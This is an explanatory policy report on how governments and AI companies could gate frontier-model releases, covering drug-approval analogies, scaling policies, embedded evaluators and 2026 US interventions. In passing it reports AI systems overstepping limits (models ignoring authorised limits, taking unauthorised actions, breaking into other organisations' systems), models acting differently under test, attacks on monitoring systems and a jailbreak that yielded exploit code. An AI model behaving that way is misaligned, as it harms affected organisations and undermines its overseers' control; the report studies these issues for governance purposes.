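The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This relative drop is harder to explain by a lack of discoveries, which should have affected both countries. Development also became slower and more expensive. An article from the Cato Institute reports that the estimated cost of a new drug reached $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the level of the early 1960s. The law probably caused much of the decline in new drugs, though the evidence isn't good enough to blame it for the whole decline.

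The study is less informative about safety. It measures money wasted on drugs that don't work, and Peltzman dealt elsewhere with drugs that injure people. He also warned that this analysis is inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. For AI, rare and very large harms are the main reason to consider requiring approval.

Later evidence suggests that speeding up approval can bring large benefits. Mulligan (2022) revisited Peltzman's work and found that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. Easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 was also followed by lower prices. But the vaccines are a special case, because waiting during a pandemic was enormously harmful and the companies still ran large trials first.

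Other drugs reach patients sooner because the FDA accepts weaker evidence. In some fields, it now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for what patients care about. It may approve a cancer drug because the drug shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether it helps people live longer. Someone then has to check whether the drug helps, but companies often leave these follow-up studies unfinished.

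Peltzman's figures don't show how much of the loss came from requiring proof of effectiveness and how much from stricter trials. They are still a good reason for an AI regulator not to assess usefulness. Customers can judge for themselves whether a model drafts a decent contract, but they are much less able to judge whether it helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers, and most of that harm would fall on other people.

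### Proposals to approve AI

Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), argued that criminal law and lawsuits would not be enough to regulate complex algorithms. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk, keep certain new ones off the market until tests had shown them to be safe and effective, and restrict how people use them. The plan predates general-purpose chatbots and works best for an algorithm with one job, such as steering a car.

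In 2023, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose models famous, others applied the idea to them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* took the FDA as its model and favoured approval gates where developers would have to prove their systems were safe.

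Carpenter, who is a historian of the FDA, and Ezell are more cautious. Drug approval is possible, they write, because regulators can identify the product and the firm, observe the tests, measure the risks, and catch people who sell without permission. Frontier AI may not yet meet these conditions, although they think it could in future.

More recent proposals try to fit approval to the way developers build and use AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes several preparatory steps before any regulator receives a veto. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that regulators authorise each use of a model instead of the model itself. They would score a proposed use on risk, alignment (whether the system pursues the goals its users intend), effects on outsiders, control and auditability. A model could then be approved for a call centre but not for a power station.

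By November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) was using whether a country requires approval, licensing or filing as one indicator of how well it controls AI. The White House has compared its own reviews of models to the FDA's, but the draft order behind the comparison ruled out compulsory licensing (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

### No agreed test

Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. Many medicines can harm the liver, for example, and doctors have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. Regulators can then use ordinary statistics to calculate how large a trial has to be. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000.

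No comparable test exists for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses and could cause harms nobody has listed. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers can run a million tests, but only of situations they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of American mortgage finance before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in real use, a problem regulators don't have with drugs.

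The AI Now Institute (2024) concludes that FDA-style approval suits finished applications better than the base models they are built on. A regulator can test whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice about dosage, but can't identify in advance every harm a base model might cause. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for base models.

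That argument is convincing for most harms, but not all. Some dangerous abilities belong to the base model and appear in every application built on it, unless safeguards prevent this. One is hacking, which testers can already measure to some extent, as OpenAI did before releasing Astra. A regulator could test for a short list of such abilities without claiming to know whether the model is safe in general.

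A score on a hacking test would be a surrogate endpoint, as tumour shrinkage is in cancer trials. It would measure what a model can do under test conditions, but not how much damage will follow from its release. The FDA had decades of patient records to check its surrogates against, while AI regulators would start with almost no comparable data.

A regulator could also base its decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Regulators already require similar documents for nuclear power plants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a 2025 EU framework already requires developers to give their reasons for deployment. Because the evidence in a safety case can differ from model to model, there is no need for one universal trial. But a judgement about an argument is easier to dispute than one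 about a number, and the regulator would need staff who could find flaws in a developer's reasoning.

### Models that change after approval

A drug remains the same molecule after the FDA approves it, but a developer may retrain an AI model every few weeks. Customers can also adapt the model or connect it to tools that give it new abilities. Requiring a new review for every change would give the regulator more applications than it can handle, but without any new reviews, the approval would soon apply to a system that nobody uses any more.

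The speed of AI development makes approval before release harder. If a review took six months, the FDA's target for priority drugs, the first Astra model would still have been under review when GPT-6.2 Astra was ready.

Medical device regulation partly solves the problem of approving AI that changes after release. The FDA had approved more than 800 devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, and a manufacturer can now ask it to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Updates within the plan need no new application. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* proposes going further by requiring developers of medical algorithms to disclose how they built them, so that hospitals and insurers can keep checking the algorithms in use.

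For a frontier model, a plan of this kind could permit changes in tone, price or speed without a new review, but require one when a dangerous ability crosses a set level. It would be less useful when a customer changes the model. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators might have to approve the actions of both a model's developer and the companies that deploy it. The deploying companies often lack the expertise to test the model, and the developer may not share the information they need.

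### Harm before release

A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without doing much harm, but an unreleased AI model can be more dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. An approval rule that starts at release would not have applied to the model involved.

This objection works against approval at the point of sale, but drug companies also need clearance earlier, before they give a drug to the first volunteer. The equivalent for AI would be clearance before a developer's staff start using a powerful model for real work, or before it is tested where it could reach outside systems. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would ask for a safety case even earlier, before development begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start by requiring notice of large training runs and might later require permission for them.

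A rule requiring approval before a developer uses a model internally is harder to enforce than one that applies at release. The FDA can see that a trial is happening partly because hospitals, outside scientists and statisticians take part in it. An AI developer can use a model on its own computers without telling anyone. Providers of computing power may notice a very large training run, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest, but they can't tell what the developer's staff do with the finished model. Enforcing the rule would therefore require inspectors with access to the company, and they would have to supervise research as well as products.

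### Open weights

In the last step of the drug system, regulators monitor a medicine after release and withdraw it if necessary. This is mostly impossible for AI models with published weights, because nobody can recall the weights. Such models therefore need approval before release more than hosted models do.

Approval is hardest to enforce for open-weight models. A foreign company can publish weights that anyone in the regulator's country can download. A domestic ban would deprive local developers of business without removing the danger, unless other countries adopted similar rules. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell think common rules matter far more for AI than for medicines.

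The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging here. European regulation used to be looser than American regulation, but it moved towards the American system, even though many people had expected competition between countries to weaken standards. Many observers now consider the European system the stricter of the two. But that convergence took decades, and a computer file is much easier to copy and carry across a border than an unapproved medicine.

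Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the American plan for voluntary reviews exempts lower-cost open models. An exemption makes sense for weak models, and it protects small developers and academics. But cost is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build capable models more cheaply.

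### Protection for large companies

A demanding approval process can protect the companies that already have approval. Marc Law's history of American food and drug regulation describes the theory that industries seek regulation because it keeps out new competitors. Small American drug companies did withdraw from developing new medicines after the 1962 drug law. But Peltzman found it hard to explain the law as a disguised cartel, because the established companies didn't seem to gain from it either.

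In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic could support regulation for that reason or because it sincerely fears what its products can do, so its support isn't good evidence of either motive.

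Requiring approval only for models with specified dangerous abilities can reduce the burden on newcomers, since a company with a modest model would not have to apply. But Carpenter and Ezell observe that an approval system works more easily when there are only a few large firms to watch. A regulator might therefore come to prefer a concentrated industry.

The regulator could also depend too heavily on the firms for expertise. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. Government can build large inspectorates, as shown by the more than 60,000 bank examiners American agencies employed in 2022, but to do the same here it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. Compulsory audits by independent firms would spread the work, although auditors who depend on the developers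 for income have reasons to be lenient.

### Free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring government permission to speak or publish. If a model or its output counts as speech, a law requiring approval before release could violate the First Amendment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that such a law would survive a challenge even if the amendment protects language models, because the approval process would give developers enough procedural safeguards.

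That may be too optimistic. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt court review, and a burden of proof on the censor. An AI agency could easily satisfy the first two conditions. The third conflicts with the central requirement of drug approval, that the company must prove its case.

The outcome of a constitutional challenge would probably depend on what the law restricts. An agency that blocks a hosted service because the service can break into computers is regulating what a product does. Publishing weights looks more like publishing a text, especially when a researcher does it so that others can study them. The constitutional objection is therefore likely to be strongest for open weights, where approval before release would matter most.

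### When a veto should begin

The FDA's power to block drugs developed in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them after they had gone on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became a requirement in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulation could develop in a similar way, starting with reporting duties. Officials would learn which tests predict real incidents before using those tests to block a release.

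The trouble with this approach is that drug regulation often advanced because of disasters, which harmed many people but left others able to change the law. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI might be difficult to recover from. A government that waits for a perfect test could therefore act too late, but copying today's FDA could delay many harmless models.

A narrow veto would avoid some of both problems. It would apply only to models that may have one of a few severe and measurable abilities, and would start before risky internal use rather than at release. The law would also have to set what happens if the regulator doesn't act. Under the pre-1962 drug rule, a drug could be sold unless the agency objected within a fixed time. The same rule would suit hosted models, because a developer can still withdraw them, and it would keep an understaffed office from blocking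 releases by falling behind. Publishing weights should require explicit approval, because a mistake would be permanent.

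## How do AI companies time their own releases, and who can check them?

Until a government has such a veto, AI companies mostly time their releases by rules they write for themselves. Anthropic published the first set, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with their own, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. By February 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had listed such policies from eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

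### From test to decision

The rules differ in detail but share a method. The company first names abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or spreading to other computers without permission. Testers then try to get the model to show those abilities. The company compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stated safeguards. If the model reaches it, the company must put those safeguards in place before going further. It can then release the model, restrict it to certain users or functions, or hold it back.

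Claude Opus 4 went through these steps in May 2025. Testers found that it might help novices build biological weapons, so it was the first Anthropic model to need the company's level 3 protections. Those protections include filters that block help with such weapons and better security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had the protections ready and released the model with them.

Under this method, the release date depends on when the model and its safeguards are finished. No one has to consider whether schools, courts or employers are ready, and a company can immediately release a model that crosses no threshold.

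### GPT-2, the first staged release

OpenAI tried a simpler approach in 2019, before companies had thresholds. Its language model GPT-2 could continue almost any text in fluent English, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published the weights of a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released |
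|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI worked with outside researchers between its staged releases of GPT-2 and published the results with the full model. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. That small difference made releasing the full model easier to defend. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

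The last finding is hard to interpret because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it without anyone noticing. OpenAI also had less reason to keep waiting after August, when two Brown University students published their own copy of the full-sized model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Staged release produces useful evidence if somebody studies the model between steps, but only until a competitor builds an equivalent model.

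### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model to only about 50 organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which maintain software that billions of people use. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

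Glasswing put differential technological development into practice by giving defenders a head start, but they had a lot of work to do in that time. When Anthropic announced the programme, more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. Anthropic said this was why it kept the details secret, so outsiders had to take the total number of flaws largely on trust.

The American government intervened in the year's releases of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, but the companies' own choices show how much discretion their rules leave them.

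In August, Anthropic disclosed that it did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was not slowing development broadly.

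### The Astra decisions

A few days later, OpenAI paused some of its work after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical hacking risks, while Anthropic still insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Within two weeks, Anthropic announced pauses too. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

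Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited these pauses to an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies. Both companies slowed down only after their models had got into other organisations' systems over the summer, and those break-ins are at least as likely to explain the pauses.

Threshold policies allow a middle course between full release and no release, which OpenAI took in September when it released Astra with its most advanced hacking functions restricted. Later that month, it took the stricter course and shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision came after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

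That decision didn't fit the usual method well, because thresholds measure what a model can do, and the problem with GPT-6.1 was its tendency to ignore limits. A company can restrict a dangerous ability to trusted customers, but a tendency like this is much harder to restrict because those customers would have the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra still came out in mid-November, so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed the series by only weeks.

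### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next pretraining run to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay did not affect models already on sale. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The same announcement included the 14-day waiting period.

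This time, Amodei said, neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

Moving senior staff is expensive, which is some evidence that Anthropic meant what it said. The timing is also evidence, because new shareholders rarely welcome a late product. Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November, reaching a value of $2 trillion on its first day before falling to around $1.3 trillion. But a reputation for caution also helps to sell AI to banks and hospitals, so neither fact proves that safety was the only motive.

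In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks careful companies can set an example that others copy, which he calls a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set this example, and that the standard it sets is still far too low. He also complains that Amodei asserts without showing that Anthropic can build such systems safely and would notice if it couldn't.

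### Rules that the company can rewrite

A company that writes its own rules can also change them. Anthropic's original policy promised to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. But the old promise was meant for situations in which stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed it while competition was intense.

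Anthropic went ahead with the November delay even though its lead over its American rivals was at most a few months. Its written policy was therefore a poor guide to what it would do. The result was good in this case, but the same freedom could let Anthropic act less cautiously than its policy suggests on another occasion.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it had a model at the third. Obsolete reported that when Claude Opus 4 reached level 3, the policy no longer contained the full definition. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 version, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. That policy left out the detailed "warning sign" tests that were part of the original promise. The revision was public, but readers would have had to compare the two documents closely to notice the omission.

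The tests have a similar problem, because the company chooses which abilities to measure, how hard its testers try and where the threshold lies. Mowshowitz doubts that a law requiring risk reports would fix this by itself, because a company determined to game the reports probably could. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California law and another that it treats as its real policy.

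A delay is even harder to verify than a test result. Outsiders never saw the schedule that had Anthropic's training run starting in November. They can't tell whether a company postponed a run for safety or because its chips arrived late, or whether some of the work is going ahead under another name. Amodei accepts the general point, writing in a line Mowshowitz quotes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

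### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have examined models for years, usually just before release. They often get limited access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They also can't see how the company uses and supervises the model internally, which GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* identifies as an important source of risk.

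Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. They come from outside organisations but work inside the company with access like an employee's. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to having them. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same "employee-like access".

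Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervision work:

- The supervisor's pay comes from the state or a levy, so a bank can't cut it off after a disagreement.
- The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows in advance what comes next.
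- The supervisor can act, for instance by freezing a product, blocking a dividend or making the bank raise more capital.

These powers help only if someone uses them. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many lesser steps but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The criticism about pay seems the weakest of the three in METR's case. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't need a fee from any one developer. But Anthropic chose METR and can decide not to renew the arrangement.

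### What the companies have allowed

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give the outside evaluator METR employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR may object to these in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

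OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
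| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Free discussion only with staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
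| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Training runs, by studying the model's internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said, "Nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule is likely to discourage the people evaluators most need to hear from. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements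 over time.

Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI instead linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, and those are easier to meet.

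The companies have some good reasons for restricting access. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and, separately, probed its public systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. But Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. The information a company most wants to protect may also show how dangerous its model is.

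### What evaluators have found, and what they still can't do

Small numbers of outside researchers, given inside access, have found flaws that AI companies missed. One METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In the autumn, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result.

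Outside researchers can't cover everything. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his view. Its three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they called significantly less reliable than that of human researchers (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

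Readers also have to trust the evaluators, because much of the evidence stays secret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report it examined relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, and that METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A superficial review can do harm if people mistake it for a thorough one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

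GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every three months, and clear procedures for raising serious concerns. A project of six weeks or four months is a start, but even following the recommendations in full would leave the decision with the company. An evaluator who thinks a training run is dangerous can warn the company and, within limits, tell the public, but no evaluator at either company is known to have the power to stop the run.

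### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues make this missing power the centre of their paper. They ask every developer, funder, regulator and user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person in the organisation has the power to stop a system, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have when they object?
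3. What will the organisation do once AI systems are producing new ones too quickly for people to examine?

To keep public relations departments from answering with statements of good intentions, they require each answer to name a person, give a date, include a number that somebody else could measure, and describe a stop that the organisation has used or tested. An organisation that has never stopped anything should say so.

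Anthropic's delayed training run does fairly well on the first question, because Amodei announced the decision under his own name, gave the old and new months, and put the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic also used its power to stop, but Amodei, the chief executive, made that decision. Rojas and Mathur name nobody who could have stopped the run if he had wanted to start it in November. The published numbers, such as the 18,000 security issues fixed, show effort, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would want to know how many decisions changed because someone objected.

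METR can look at the preparations and publish its concerns, but it has no known power to stop the run from starting in January. Anthropic says that before it uses major changes to its algorithms in training, it now assesses whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. Some of those changes may concern the model's architecture, which METR is not allowed to see.

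Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They don't treat any particular ratio of the two as safe. They want to reveal "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last one. OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood how much it mattered until an audit in July.

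Anthropic has also had review debt. Its latest risk report came out in mid-August, and METR published its reviews of two sections about ten and twelve weeks later, on 20 October and 5 November. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had tested before release. The intervals overstate how long the checking took, because they include time when nobody was working on the reviews, but both are longer than a six-week delay.

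A longer delay wouldn't necessarily help, because what matters is whether the checks are finished. Anthropic has already handled this on a smaller scale. In the summer, it told its reassigned engineers which criteria they had to meet before returning to product work. It could publish a similar list for the January run and let METR report whether the company had met it. METR would not have a veto, but outsiders would at least know if Anthropic started the run before meeting the criteria.

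## What powers over release do governments have, and how did they use them in 2026?

Unlike METR, which can publish its objections, a government can stop a company's plans. It can use a legal power, or the company may agree to its request rather than test whether it has one. The American government did both in 2026, although Congress had passed no law on the release of frontier models. Within a few months, the White House stopped Anthropic from offering one model to more customers, a Commerce Department order took two others offline, and officials slowed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

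### The refusal over Mythos

In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders early access to Mythos. It soon wanted to add more organisations, but the White House refused and Anthropic complied. Mowshowitz, who relays the press reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubts that officials had any legal power to refuse, but thinks Anthropic would have been unwise to test this by going ahead.

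Officials had a reasonable interest in the size of the programme. Adding members raises the risk that the model will leak, but software makers who are left out have to look for flaws in their products without its help. The government also has intelligence about foreign attackers that Anthropic lacks. But security may not have been the only motive. The European Union was pressing Anthropic to include important European firms, and Anthropic wanted to agree. Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether the White House was worried about security or wanted to punish the Europeans.

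Neil Chilson, an American technology policy analyst, thought this refusal did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent. He argued that informal decisions favour well-connected companies and can be even worse than formal regulation, because a company can plan around rules it knows but otherwise has to keep officials happy.

The government already had a more orderly process for examining models, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI had agreements to examine models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in the spring. But the tests were only for information, and no result had ever stopped a release.

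### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and security on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

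An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. It can't impose new duties on companies unless Congress has passed a law allowing it to. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security 60 days to build two things.

One was a classified benchmark for measuring how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA probably knows more about hacking than a civilian testing body would, but it is much less used to explaining itself in public. The order gives only a consulting role to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

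The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", so the period ends at limited release, not general release. Newspapers often called this a 30-day review before release, which is slightly misleading. If a developer planned a limited release on 1 September and a general one on 1 October, officials could have the model from early August, almost two months before the public. The difference would hardly matter for a model like Astra, which went from limited to general release in one day.

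The framework's scope is narrow, so it wouldn't cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The order also addresses a problem that more testing can't solve: developers had found far more flaws than anyone had fixed. It created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and distribute fixes. In terms of the earlier worked example, the clearinghouse makes a delay more productive, and it requires no power over releases.

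Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit probably reassured developers more than it should have, because it applies only to what agencies do under the order. Another clause preserves every power agencies hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

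### The shutdown of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company switched off both models for everyone to make sure it complied, and announced this the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

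The directive was an export control. American export law covers giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as well as sending it abroad, so the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

Export law is poorly suited to the danger the government seems to have had in mind. According to Anthropic, officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, meaning to get around its safeguards with cleverly worded requests. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and the directive stopped both only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

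The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, a partner in Glasswing. They had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In the 30 June post, Anthropic said it had tested older and weaker models. It reported that several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

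If that is right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, who could have switched to another model the same evening. An American export order also couldn't have withdrawn the Chinese model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the directive contained no details to compare with its account. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

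Reports disagree about how long the restrictions lasted because they measure different things. The controls were in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, until 1 July. Mythos 5 came back earlier for some users. The government approved it on 26 June for a group of American organisations, more than 100 according to 9to5Mac, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners.

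The Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing. But Anthropic made these promises after losing its best product for nearly three weeks, and they included much of what the executive order had invited developers to offer voluntarily.

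Anthropic objected that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It still wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress sets in law and that is based on technical facts.

Its more useful response was to propose a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four parts:

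- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
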